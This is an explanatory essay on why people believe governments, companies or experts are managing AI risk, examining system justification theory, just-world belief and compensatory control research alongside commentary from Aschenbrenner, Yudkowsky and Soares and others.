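# System justification and the belief that authorities will manage AI risk

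## What does it mean to believe that someone is handling AI risk?

AI risk is the chance of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some people who hear of it assume that a competent authority is managing it, whether a government, a company that builds the systems or a body of experts. Why people hold this assumption, called institutional confidence, is a separate question from whether it is true. Psychologists have proposed a motive, system justification, to see the institutions one lives under as fair and legitimate, and this may explain why people hold the assumption. Even if it does, those institutions could be managing the risk well or badly.

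Someone who holds this belief might say that clever people are working on AI risk and won't let it get out of hand. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, flatly denied this in June 2024. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* forecasts superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by the end of the decade. In its last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he writes that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". He says that children imagine heroic scientists, very able soldiers and "calm leaders who are on it", but he reports finding "just a few folks behind the scenes" trying desperately to keep things from falling apart.

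The denial is narrower than it sounds, because Aschenbrenner thinks a few hundred people do understand what is coming and calls the dangers manageable, provided that nobody tries to improvise. In the essay, he also expects the US government to help by absorbing the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He took a similar position in an earlier post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), where he compared roughly 300 AI safety researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning as a whole, and counted about seven people on the relevant team at OpenAI, which then employed some 400. Yet he was optimistic, partly because he remembered how the United States went from dismissing COVID-19 to locking down within a couple of weeks.

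Believing that someone is handling AI risk is different from believing that someone will handle it when it gets serious. Aschenbrenner rejected the first belief but held something close to the second. We can check whether someone is handling the risk now, at least in principle, by counting staff and reading plans. It is much harder to test what authorities will do in a future emergency, and a person who gives up the first belief under questioning can switch to the second.

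Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Aschenbrenner, who complains that too few serious people have taken up the job. Their main complaint is that nobody knows how to do it. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that any team using modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and add that even if it were possible, an AI company would almost certainly get it wrong.

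### Adults in the room

The people Aschenbrenner could not find are usually called "the adults in the room", a phrase from ordinary politics. In June 2015 Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, said that the stalled talks over Greece's debt needed a dialogue "with adults in the room". An AFP report in Tengrinews, *IMF's Lagarde says Greece talks need 'adults in the room'*, interpreted this as criticism of Greek officials. Yanis Varoufakis, then Greece's finance minister, later made the phrase the title of his exposé of the European establishment. One of his predecessors, George Papaconstantinou, has described Europe as "the only adult in the room", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Former Greek minister remembers Eurogroup mauling*.

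These uses suggest that people who talk about "adults in the room" are ranking the parties to a dispute by maturity, and that they seldom specify what the adults would do. *Giving adulthood a bad name*, a 2010 language column in The Christian Science Monitor, points out that "grown-up" sounds like a child's word, because children are the ones who worry about whether the grown-ups can hear. Someone who trusts that there are adults in the room is, to that extent, taking the role of a child and leaving the responsibility to others.

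In arguments about AI, the phrase is mostly used to warn that there are no adults, hidden or otherwise. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) suggests that people inside the AI companies, where outsiders might expect to find the adults, have been looking for them too. The article describes, among other things, a debate within OpenAI over how far and how fast the race can safely go.

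### Four claims in one

"Someone is handling AI risk" is really a bundle of four claims:

1. A responsible body exists.
2. That body understands the risk.
3. It has both the power and the incentive to act.
4. The believer therefore need do nothing.

The existence of a responsible body is the easiest of these to establish, and people tend to treat evidence for it as evidence for the rest. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. This is good evidence that somebody has the job, but weak evidence that they can do it, since the companies need such teams because nobody writes these systems line by line and their makers have to investigate them after building them.

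Understanding is a separate matter, and it can be incomplete. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). A body may also understand one danger but not another. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). In a statement quoted by TheWrap, he rated the risk from present models as low but also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Someone who heard only the remark about present models would be more confident than Hubinger is.

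Action requires both power and incentive, but often the people who have one lack the other. President Trump has a good deal of power over American AI companies, but in September 2026 he was resisting calls for a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts*. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes how the heads of those companies acknowledge that the technology could be catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful. A company that would like to slow down may reasonably fear that its rivals won't. Power also has a technical side, and the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares applies to it. Even a regulator with full legal authority and every wish to use it could not order engineers to apply a method that nobody has invented.

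The fourth claim, that the believer need do nothing, is a weak inference from the other three. Even if a fire brigade exists, understands fires, and is able and willing to put them out, someone still has to call it. Public bodies often act because voters, journalists or their own staff press them to, and that pressure weakens if everyone assumes they are already doing their job. A person may also be quite sure that nobody is in charge and still do nothing, because nothing they could do seems likely to help. Inaction alone is therefore poor evidence of confidence in institutions.

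Separating these claims helps in interpreting surveys, because a respondent who says they trust the government on AI might mean that an agency exists, that its staff are competent, or only that it is the proper body to act. People can also hold part of the belief without stating it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay on stories in which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) takes over, observes that such stories usually assume the civilisation defending itself is reasonably competent, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. The people who write these stories are not complacent about AI, but they may have built some confidence in institutions into their premises without noticing.

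### Minimising and delegating

A person can reach the same calm in two ways. One is minimising, which means thinking the danger is small. The computer scientist Cal Newport minimises the specific danger from superintelligence in his essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He still thinks AI can cause harm, but he blames this on companies' reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence. He thinks they could avoid the harm by concentrating on useful products and sensible safety rules.

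The other route, delegating, is to accept the danger and think that someone else is dealing with it. Aschenbrenner once thought this way, recalling in the 2023 post that from afar he believed the field had plenty of people and money. Seeing the field up close changed his view of the staffing, but it did not have to change his view of the danger.

A little arithmetic shows why the two are so easy to confuse. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe a person would expect if no authority did anything, and let *m* be the share of that chance which they expect authorities to remove. The risk they feel they are living with is then

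*R* = *p* × (1 − *m*).

In an invented example, a minimiser puts *p* at 2% and expects the authorities to remove none of that risk, so *m* is zero. A delegator puts *p* at 20% but expects the authorities to remove nine tenths of it. Both estimate the remaining risk at 2%, so they may well tell a pollster they are equally worried, even though they disagree widely about the initial danger and what the government will do about it.

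Evidence for minimising is therefore not evidence for delegating. An experiment might show that people who want to defend their society become more doubtful that some danger is real. That finding would be about *p*. It would leave open whether those people trust anyone to manage the danger, since people who see no threat have little need for a protector. People can also trust a protector strongly while thinking the threat is large, just as they can keep their savings in an insured bank while believing that banks sometimes fail. To distinguish minimising from delegating, a study has to measure beliefs about the size of the unmanaged danger separately from beliefs about the quality of its management.

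Policymakers "are inclined to dismiss these concerns as overblown and speculative", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. If so, a citizen who accepts the danger and relies on policymakers to deal with it is relying on people who doubt that it is serious. Some of the people handling the risk are also confident that it can be managed. Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) that most staff at the AI companies still expected to steer the technology without damage to society, even though their employers admitted the risk.

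### Motivated belief

A belief is motivated when a person holds it partly because it is comforting or useful. If the belief became less pleasant while the evidence stayed the same, the person would hold it less firmly. Wanting to believe something is more likely to change how people treat evidence than to make them simply decide to believe it. For example, they might check an alarming article for mistakes but accept a reassuring one without checking.

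Plenty of reassuring beliefs have other origins. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, give reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly in areas where safety is critical. A reader whom they persuade may end up calmer, but the calm is then a result of the argument. Simple error can reassure people too. In a review of biases that might affect judgements about AI, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, describe the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe what one has heard many times. If companies keep repeating that their products are safe, people could come to believe it whether or not there are good grounds, and a steady run of doomsday headlines could mislead them the other way. No wish for comfort is needed in either case. (Roy-Stang and Davies offer this as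 a prediction about AI for researchers to test.)

A motivated belief may also be true. A nervous passenger in turbulence believes that the pilots are competent, partly because the alternative is unbearable, and the pilots nearly always are competent. But the motive makes the belief weaker evidence for other people. Suppose that 80% of people would think AI risk was under control if it were, and 40% would think so if it were not. Meeting a believer then doubles the odds that it is under control. If a desire for comfort raises the 40% to 80%, meeting a believer does not change the odds, and finding out whether the risk is under control requires examining the authorities themselves.

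One comment under Aschenbrenner's 2023 post mixes the two kinds of argument. The commenter questions people's motives, complaining of "people desperate to believe" that alignment is solvable, and worries that talk of solving it gives citizens and politicians the impression that very smart people are taking care of things. The commenter also argues that human values conflict too much for any AI to align with all of them. Only the argument about values bears on whether alignment is possible, and its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone is desperate to believe.

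People who doubt the danger also question the motives of those who warn of it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Anthropic's warnings a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic", according to The Daily Wire. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) were milder, saying that the two companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no company ties are just as concerned. The timing of the leaders' warnings is good evidence against the alleged motive, but little evidence of the danger. The agreement of unaffiliated researchers is stronger evidence of the danger, because they lack that particular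 reason to exaggerate.

Aschenbrenner had already founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence when *Situational Awareness* came out, as Axios mentioned in its 2024 summary of the essay. His stake in the subject is a reason to check his claim that no team is coming, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

### How researchers look for a motive

Researchers test whether comfort strengthens people's faith in authorities in a few standard ways. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. If people who trust the government also worry less about AI, trust might reduce worry, worry might erode trust, or something else, such as political allegiance, might affect both. An experiment can test whether one thing causes another. For example, researchers might randomly assign half the participants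 to read that a problem is hopelessly complicated and half to read that it is simple. If the groups' trust then differs by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they read.

Effect size describes how big such a difference is. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of scores (their standard deviation). Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group when *d* is 0.2, and above about 79% when *d* is 0.8. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

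In a preregistered replication, researchers repeat an earlier study and commit publicly to their method and analysis before collecting the data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, which can make an effect appear where there is none. When a large preregistered replication fails to find an effect that a small original study found, the replication usually deserves more weight.

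## Why would people want to see their institutions as sound?

System justification is the best-known proposed motive for confidence in institutions. The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed it in 1994 to explain why people who do badly out of a social order sometimes defend it, not to explain attitudes to risk or technology. For example, some members of low-status groups accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves, and some think better of a higher-status group than of their own, which psychologists call outgroup favouritism.

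The theories of the time explained this poorly. Social psychologists had shown that people stand up for themselves and their own groups, so one would expect those at the bottom of a society to resent it. Jost (2019), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, recalls questions that bothered him as a student, such as why some women feel entitled to lower salaries than men and why poor people often oppose the redistribution of wealth. He took part of his answer from Marxist and feminist writers, who use "false consciousness" to mean false beliefs that help keep the believer oppressed. Jost wanted to study this as something that happens in individual minds, using surveys and experiments.

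*System Justification*, by Jost, Liviatan and colleagues, reports that more than 80% of the poorest respondents to one American survey agreed that large differences in income are necessary to get people to work hard. It also describes a study in Bolivia in which Henry and Saul asked children aged 10 to 15 about their government. Indigenous children were much poorer than the others, yet they approved more of the Hispanic-run government and distrusted it less. Jost and colleagues admit that the children may only have been telling adults what they thought adults wanted to hear. Tests of automatic associations leave less room for such answers. In those tests, according to Jost, often 40% or 50% of a disadvantaged group, and sometimes more, favour the advantaged group over their own.

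### What Jost and Banaji proposed

Psychologists already accepted that people want to think well of themselves and their own group. Jost and Banaji proposed that people also want to think well of the arrangements they live under. A rich person can easily do all three, but for a poor person they conflict, because calling the economy fair implies that the poor deserve what they get. The theory makes the bold claim that poor people sometimes defend the system even when this means thinking less well of themselves or their group.

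Jost restated the theory in a book in 2020. In a summary of it, Jost (2021), in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, sets out five tenets:

1. People want to defend the status quo, often without being aware of it.
2. The strength of this wish varies with the person and the situation.
3. Defending the system answers needs for certainty, safety and belonging.
4. It makes people feel better about things as they are.
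5. It has costs. Members of disadvantaged groups may pay with their self-esteem and health, and people of every rank become less willing to press for change.

He does not claim that people always see their society as fair. Other motives can outweigh this one, and the same person may defend the economy while attacking the government.

Jost first explained the motive by the comfort it brings. The social theorist Jon Elster had already pointed out that the benefits of an illusion cannot by themselves explain why people have it. Most people would be happier if they believed they had won the lottery, for example, but hardly any of them believe it. Jost therefore looked for needs that could produce the belief, and settled on the three in his list. Challenging the status quo goes against all three, because it means accepting uncertainty about what will replace it, some danger, and the risk of losing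 friends.

Believing that someone is handling AI risk can meet all three needs, because it settles an open question, makes the world seem safer, and spares a person from being the only one in a group who is worried. It is less clear whether the needs produce faith in authorities. The experiments that Jost cites found, for instance, that time pressure, alcohol and reminders of death push people towards conservative attitudes. He counts conservatism as a way of justifying the system, but liking tradition is quite different from believing that an agency is competent.

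The evidence that system justification comforts people is mixed. In one experiment that Jost describes, people who read rags-to-riches stories felt less distress and moral outrage than a control group, and were then less keen to volunteer or give money to help the disadvantaged. In another, people who scored low on a measure of economic system justification showed signs of bodily arousal, including a furrowed brow, as they watched videos about homelessness, but high scorers did not. Long-term comfort is harder to establish. *Across borders and time*, a doctoral thesis by Valdes (2025), followed New Zealanders through four waves of a survey. A standard analysis suggested that people who justified the system more became more satisfied with their lives over time. The effect disappeared under a stricter method, which separates changes within one person from lasting differences between people.

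### Is it really a motive?

Jost argues that people think well of their society partly because doing so is comforting, and not only because they absorbed that opinion from parents, schools and newspapers. His main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers criticise the system and see whether people defend it. Typically half the participants read that their society is deteriorating and the other half read that it is working well. Jost counts 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticism or threat made people defend the status quo more, for example by preferring domestic products to foreign ones. Someone who had merely absorbed a flattering picture of their country would have no obvious reason to defend it more after reading a bad report. This is a fair argument, but a list of published successes does not show how often the effect fails to appear, because researchers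 tend not to publish failures.

A motive could also change what people perceive. *System justification makes income gaps appear smaller* reports eight studies with 4,113 participants, one of them preregistered and representative of the US population on key measures. People who wanted to believe that the economic system was fair perceived the same income gaps as smaller. The parallel for AI would be minimising, where the motive makes the risk look smaller.

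Outside the laboratory, researchers usually measure system justification with eight statements that Aaron Kay and Jost published in 2003, including "Most policies serve the greater good" and "In general, you find society to be fair". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9 (strong agreement). Kay and Jost designed the scale to assess how fair, legitimate and justifiable people think the prevailing social system is, according to *System Justification*, a reference page from UBC's Sauder School of Business.

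Conservatives score higher than left-wingers on the general system justification scale in the United States, Britain, Hungary and many other countries, but in a 2017 survey of nearly 25,000 people in France the pattern was reversed. Jost thinks this is because liberty, equality and fraternity have become the French establishment's creed. Before the 2016 American election, high scorers on the general scale tended to prefer Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, while people who strongly justified the economic system tended to prefer Trump. An American's faith in business is therefore a poor guide to their faith in government. The two may well differ on AI, because companies build the systems and governments are supposed to restrain them.

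### When the motive grows stronger, and whether AI risk qualifies

Kay and Justin Friesen argued in *On Social Stability and Social Change* (2011) that people defend the system mainly when something threatens it, when they depend on it, when they cannot leave it, and when they feel little control over their own lives. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, a news item about their article, gives an example for most of these situations.

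Support for President George W. Bush, Congress and the police rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one of the experiments on Jost's list, German participants rated their political system as more legitimate after a reminder of the terrorist attacks in Madrid. AI could threaten a system in much the same way, as a dangerous force from outside. A warning like Aschenbrenner's, that no competent team is coming, is a different sort of threat because it criticises the institutions themselves, much like the texts about national decline. Either might lead people to defend the system. But Jost says that the motive grows especially when the critics are outsiders. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who run AI companies or used to work for them, so AI risk only partly meets the condition of threat.

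AI risk meets the condition of dependence much better. No private citizen can inspect models that a company has not released, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has to rely on somebody else. In one experiment, researchers led some students to feel dependent on their university and others to feel dependent on the government. Each group defended a funding policy when it came from the institution they felt dependent on and disapproved of it when it came from the other. If this effect carries over to AI, a sense of dependence on the government should raise confidence in the government but have little effect on anyone's opinion of OpenAI. A person who never thinks about AI won't feel dependent on anybody for protection from it, so the condition would not apply.

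People who feel unable to leave their society may be more inclined to defend it. In one study, participants learned that men in their country earned 20% more than women. Those who felt unable to emigrate attributed the gap to innate differences between the sexes instead of blaming the system. This finding may not apply to a runaway AI system, even though nobody could emigrate to escape one, because being unable to escape a danger is different from being unable to leave a society. In related research, the psychologist Kristin Laurin found that Americans of both parties rated Donald Trump more favourably a week after his inauguration than a week before it. People who come to see powerful AI as inevitable might similarly warm to it, without trusting regulators any more than before.

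The evidence for this condition is also shaky. In *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White (2018) gave 240 people either a text saying that leaving the United States would become harder, which had worked in earlier research, or a version with the opposite message. The two groups' system justification differed by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to distinguish from chance. Trump and White suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect a small effect, or that some participants may have seen the text in other studies. Their main question was whether learning about rising economic inequality makes people defend the system more. It did not in one large experiment and two smaller ones, and in the large one higher earners became slightly less inclined to defend the system.

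Low personal control is the condition that AI risk appears to meet most clearly, because ordinary people have almost no influence on what AI companies do. People who feel little control over their lives are more willing to endorse leaders and systems that offer order, an idea psychologists have developed into compensatory control theory. However, the studies are about control over one's own life, and many people feel in control of their jobs and families while having no say over AI.

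Dependence and low control are therefore the best reasons to suspect system justification in beliefs about AI. Kay and Friesen drew their conditions from research on other subjects, so this is an argument by analogy. Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) add in a later review, *System justification*, that people in such situations may also prefer to stay ignorant of serious social problems. Someone who avoided news about AI for that reason would still look calm, but would never form a view on how well anyone was managing it.

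### The belief in a just world

An older theory describes a different source of reassurance. In 1966 the psychologist Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons recruited 72 women students for what they presented as a study of how people read emotional cues. The students watched another young woman, secretly working with the experimenters, try to learn a set of pairs. Whenever she made a mistake, she appeared to receive a painful electric shock.

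Halfway through, some of the students could vote to have the victim receive money instead of shocks. Nearly all of them did, according to *Who Believes in a Just World*, and the experimenters told them that the change would go ahead. Other students learned that the shocks would continue in a second session and that they could do nothing about it. Then all the students rated the victim. *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (Lerner and Simmons, 1966) reports that the students who were powerless to help her and expected to see her suffer again devalued her. Students who had rescued her found her more attractive. Two further versions of the experiment suggested that students judged the victim more harshly the more innocent she seemed.

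Lerner concluded that people need to believe the world is just, meaning that people generally get what they deserve. Futility Closet's *The Just World Phenomenon* (2014) quotes a passage saying that people "would be virtually incapacitated" without confidence that the right actions bring good results and prevent bad ones. Seeing an innocent person suffer threatens that confidence. Observers will restore justice by helping if they can, but if they can't, they may restore it in their minds by deciding that the victim is not so innocent.

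Lerner and Simmons inferred belief in a just world from how people rated a victim. Questionnaires measure it directly, through agreement with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice" (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025, *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*). The two methods can give different results, because many people would reject that statement and still feel, on hearing of a burglary, that the owners should have locked the back door.

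Just-world belief and system justification overlap, and one item on Kay and Jost's system justification scale is about people usually getting what they deserve. Jost and colleagues distinguish the two by motive. In Lerner's just-world theory, people want actual justice and explain injustice away only when they cannot correct it. In Jost's theory, they want the existing order to look just. A strong believer in a just world should therefore choose a fairer alternative when one is available, while a strong defender of the system is likely to disparage the alternative and keep the existing system.

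The difference between just-world belief and system justification matters for AI because people can believe the world is just without believing that anyone manages it. Someone might feel that humanity has done nothing to deserve extinction and so find the prospect hard to believe, which would be a form of minimising. System justification concerns actual institutions, so it is a better candidate for explaining delegation. In Lerner's experiment, the students who had a vote used it and the reassuring distortion appeared among those who had none, which is hopeful for those who want the public to act.

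### Fairness is not competence

System justification theory is chiefly about whether people see an order as fair and legitimate, whereas the belief that the authorities have AI under control is about competence. A fair government can be unable to test an AI model, and a secretive, unelected body might be very good at it.

Kay and Jost's system justification scale does not directly measure whether people think officials are competent. The supporting material to *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?* prints all eight statements. The one closest to competence is "In general, the American political system operates as it should", but someone may agree with it only because they think the system follows its own rules. Most of the others concern fairness, opportunity, national pride or whether people get what they deserve. Researchers average the eight answers, so a person can score high while doubting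 that officials are good at their jobs.

The most direct evidence connecting system justification to belief in authorities' competence comes from a 2005 experiment by Kay, Jost and another colleague. Americans who had read that their society was in decline judged powerful people to be more intelligent and more independent than did Americans who had read that it was doing well. In a similar experiment in Israel, Jews of both higher-status and lower-status background rated the higher-status group as more intelligent and ambitious after reading about national decline. In Jost's account, people make inequality look legitimate by crediting those on top with qualities that would justify their position. A threat to the system can therefore improve opinions of powerful people's ability, but a stereotype that the powerful are clever is not a judgement that a particular agency can handle a particular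 danger.

Jost reports that people who felt more dependent on educational authorities, the government or the police also had more trust and confidence in them and deferred to them more. This confidence plausibly includes a belief that the authorities are competent. However, the finding is a correlation, and people may let themselves depend on institutions because they already have grounds to trust them.

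When the Federal Emergency Management Agency badly failed to rescue people from the flooding after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many Americans blamed the victims for their fate instead of admitting that the agency had failed, according to the Association for Psychological Science. This example from outside the laboratory is the closest to AI because it concerns a public body's ability to deal with a disaster, but it is also the weakest evidence. It is an interpretation of events with no comparison group, and people may blame flood victims for reasons unrelated to protecting an agency's reputation.

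System justification theory therefore gives a reason to expect that people will exaggerate the competence of institutions they depend on, as well as their fairness, but there is only modest support for extending the theory to competence. Testing this requires questions about competence itself, not just an average score on the general scale.

### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

Critics have attacked the theory's starting point. In a 2003 article, Jost and his colleagues went beyond the claim that disadvantaged people sometimes support the system. They argued that those who suffer most from it may, under some conditions, support it most, because they have the most unpleasant conflict to resolve. Researchers now call this claim the status-legitimacy hypothesis. Surveys gave it some support, finding that low-income and minority Americans were more likely than others to trust the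 government and to think economic inequality legitimate.

Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used large surveys from the United States and many other countries to test whether disadvantaged people trust institutions such as the government, the police and the banks more than advantaged people do. In most of the analyses, the average effect was close to zero or ran the opposite way, with advantaged people more trusting. Brandt also checked whether the hypothesis held better in countries with more inequality or more civil liberties, and found little sign that it did. He concluded that the effect is not robust. The open-science group FORRT lists the result as a failed replication of the 2003 article in its online register of replications, under *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*. More recent data don't support the hypothesis either.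 *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* covers 12,788 people in 30 countries, and those who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate, although the pattern varied.

Jost replies that he never made the sweeping claim. The 2003 article stated explicitly that disadvantaged people are not always, or even usually, the system's strongest supporters, because self-interest and loyalty to their own group work against that support. He adds that Brandt extended the hypothesis to gender and education, which the original research did not cover, and that the null results also count against rival theories. If people judged institutions by self-interest, the rich should have been clearly more trusting than the poor, and in Brandt's data they mostly weren't. Researchers would still need to explain why working-class people defend the status quo about as much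 as everyone else.

Jost's reply about self-interest works well against Brandt's results but is weaker against the 30-country data, where status did matter in the way self-interest predicts. Jost and colleagues had also presented strong support among the worst off as the finding that other theories could least explain. His milder claim gives up that finding, so the case for a special motive now depends much more on the threat experiments. Confidence about AI, however, requires only a wish, among people of any rank, to think well of the institutions they rely on, so it does not depend on the strong hypothesis.

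### Is a separate motive necessary?

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears deny that there is any such separate wish. They accept that people justify systems, including ones that harm them, and they think ordinary group psychology can explain it. They work in the tradition of social identity theory, according to which people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, offer several explanations of this kind. Three of them had already appeared in a 2018 article, to which Jost responded at length:

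- **Recognising reality.** Low-status people may just be acknowledging that another group does better, as a losing football team admits that the other side won.
- **Loyalty to a larger group.** A poor American who defends America's economy may be favouring a group to which they belong, namely Americans.
- **Hope.** People may support a system because they expect their own group to rise within it.

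Jost thinks the football comparison supports his own view, because a team that says "we lost" has already accepted the rules and the referee. Otherwise it would say that the other side cheated. On loyalty, he borrows the psychologist Robbie Sutton's point that people belong to a group but are only affected by a system. Nobody, for example, is a member of a university ranking table. In reply to the argument about hope, Jost points to a survey of low-income Americans in which 24% believed that they might one day be rich and 47% did not. The optimists scored no higher on system justification than the others.

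The critics then tested the role of hope themselves. In *Why do women support socio‐economic systems that favour men more?*, Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues reported three preregistered experiments with 1,100 women in total. Women who identified strongly with other women supported systems that have favoured men mostly when they were hopeful about future equality. Jost's theory implies that support should have been greater when participants were not thinking about their group's interests, but the researchers found no consistent evidence of this. Valdes compared the two explanations around New Zealand's 2023 election and got a mixed result. Winners and losers mostly judged the system in line with their interests, as the critics would expect. But among disadvantaged people on the losing side, a sense that the system was under threat explained continued support better than optimism did, which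 favours Jost.

Jost, Bertin and colleagues (2023), in *Rejoinder to Rubin, Owuamalam, Spears, and Caricati (2023)*, objected that most of the critics' hypotheses assume what they are supposed to explain. The critics expect loyal members of a low-status group to support a system that they already regard as stable and legitimate, and regarding it as legitimate is most of what system justification means. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *Social identity explanations of system justification*, replied that they do take the existing legitimacy of social arrangements as given, and that people may either passively acknowledge or actively support those arrangements. The two sides therefore disagree about where explanation should start. Jost asks the better question, which is why people find such arrangements legitimate to begin with, though his answer is not necessarily right.

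The largest body of evidence in the dispute is the 2025 meta-analysis by Caricati and colleagues, whose authors include Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears. They combined 359 results from 84 papers, covering 395,855 people, to see whether those who identify more strongly with a group also justify the system more. Jost's theory predicts that in disadvantaged groups the two should conflict, and so the correlation should be negative. The critics predict a positive one, provided that people see the social hierarchy as stable and legitimate. Overall the correlation was 0.11, which is weak. The figures for particular groups and identities, in units close to ordinary correlations, are more informative:

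| Who, and what they identify with | Link with system justification |
|---|---|
| High-status groups, all identities | 0.19 |
| Low-status groups, all identities | 0.01 |
| Low-status groups, their nation | 0.31 |
| Low-status groups, a subgroup such as an ethnic group | −0.02 |
| Low-status groups, a political identity such as feminist | −0.34 |

The subgroup figure is practically zero, which is awkward for both sides. When the researchers looked only at hierarchies that had changed little in recent decades, such as social class, the correlation rose to 0.11, as the critics' model implies. That is a small effect, and the researchers decided which hierarchies were stable without data on whether the participants saw them that way. None of the studies experimentally changed people's sense of identity, so the figures cannot establish cause and effect.

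The result for national identity is the critics' strongest evidence, because it suggests that people may defend their country's institutions out of ordinary patriotism. Jost had already answered this point in part. He and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that such a link makes perfect sense to them, and he had argued earlier that identification alone cannot explain working-class conservatism, because one must first explain why poor people identify with rich ones. Caricati and colleagues reply that once he grants the link, group loyalty becomes hard to rule out as the explanation.

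This dispute matters less for beliefs about AI than its length suggests. Patriotism and hope are motives too, so a person who trusted the government with AI out of national pride would still hold a motivated belief. Only the first of the critics' explanations, that people are recognising reality, involves no motive. The rival motives do lead to different predictions. If national pride is at work, the strongest patriots should be the most confident in their own government's handling of AI, however little they feel they depend on it. If Jost and Kay are right, confidence should rise with dependence even among people who care little for their country.

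## Do people trust the government more with problems they do not understand?

Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay tested whether depending on the government makes people more confident in it by giving them problems that were hard to follow. In the five studies in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), people who found an issue difficult tended to trust the government more to deal with it, or preferred not to hear about it. This is the closest evidence there is to the AI case. Few people understand how an AI model works, and Shepherd and Kay asked directly about competence, for example whether the agencies in charge "know what they are doing", which the general system justification scale hardly covers.

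### Borrowing control from God and the government

Shepherd and Kay built on compensatory control theory, which starts from the idea that people find randomness hard to bear and want to believe that something controls events. People who feel in charge of their own lives can meet this need themselves, but others may look to an outside power, such as a government or a God who intervenes in the world.

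*God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) tested the theory in several ways. In the best-known experiment, people described something good that had happened to them in the past few months. Half described an event they had controlled completely, and half an event they had not controlled at all. Those who wrote about having no control then expressed more belief in a God who controls events, but not in God as a creator, which suggests that they wanted control from religion and not just comfort.

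In another of the experiments, people were more inclined to defend their social and political system after the researchers lowered their sense of control. Data from 67 countries also fitted the theory, with people who felt less personal control supporting government control more. The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside systems, people had stronger illusions of personal control.

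### From confusion to avoidance

People often know little about public issues that worry them. Shepherd and Kay cite an American survey in which 89% of respondents worried about rising fuel costs but nearly 40% could not identify a fossil fuel. One might expect worried people to read up on the subject. Shepherd and Kay proposed that many do the opposite, in four steps:

1. People who do not understand an issue feel helpless to do anything about it.
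2. Because they feel helpless, they feel dependent on the government.
3. It is uncomfortable to find fault with someone you depend on, so they trust the government more.
4. They avoid information that might disturb this trust, and so they stay ignorant.

Shepherd and Kay concede that the step from ignorance to dependence may involve no motive. Someone who cannot repair a bridge really does depend on engineers. The step from dependence to trust is surprising, because people who depend on an authority have good reason to watch it closely, and a harder problem is, other things being equal, a reason to doubt that anyone can solve it.

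### Does confusion raise trust?

In the simplest test, 48 students on a Canadian campus read about two obscure, experimental energy sources, plasma toroid fusion and electrodynamic fusion. Half read a plain description and half read one full of jargon. They then rated how much they trusted Canada's energy agencies to manage each technology. Trust averaged 5.39 on a 9-point scale after the plain description and 6.31 after the jargon (*d* = 0.61, *p* = .04). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two descriptions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05.

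Shepherd and Kay then tested whether dependence linked confusion to trust. They gave 46 students an easy or a difficult description of cellulosic biofuel and showed them pictures of characters labelled "public" and "government". The students rated how well each picture represented the real relationship between the two. Those who read the difficult text rated pictures of dependence higher (5.13 against 4.28), but not pictures of affection or equality. They also trusted the agencies more (5.37 against 4.53, again *d* = 0.61), and students who saw more dependence tended to trust the agencies more.

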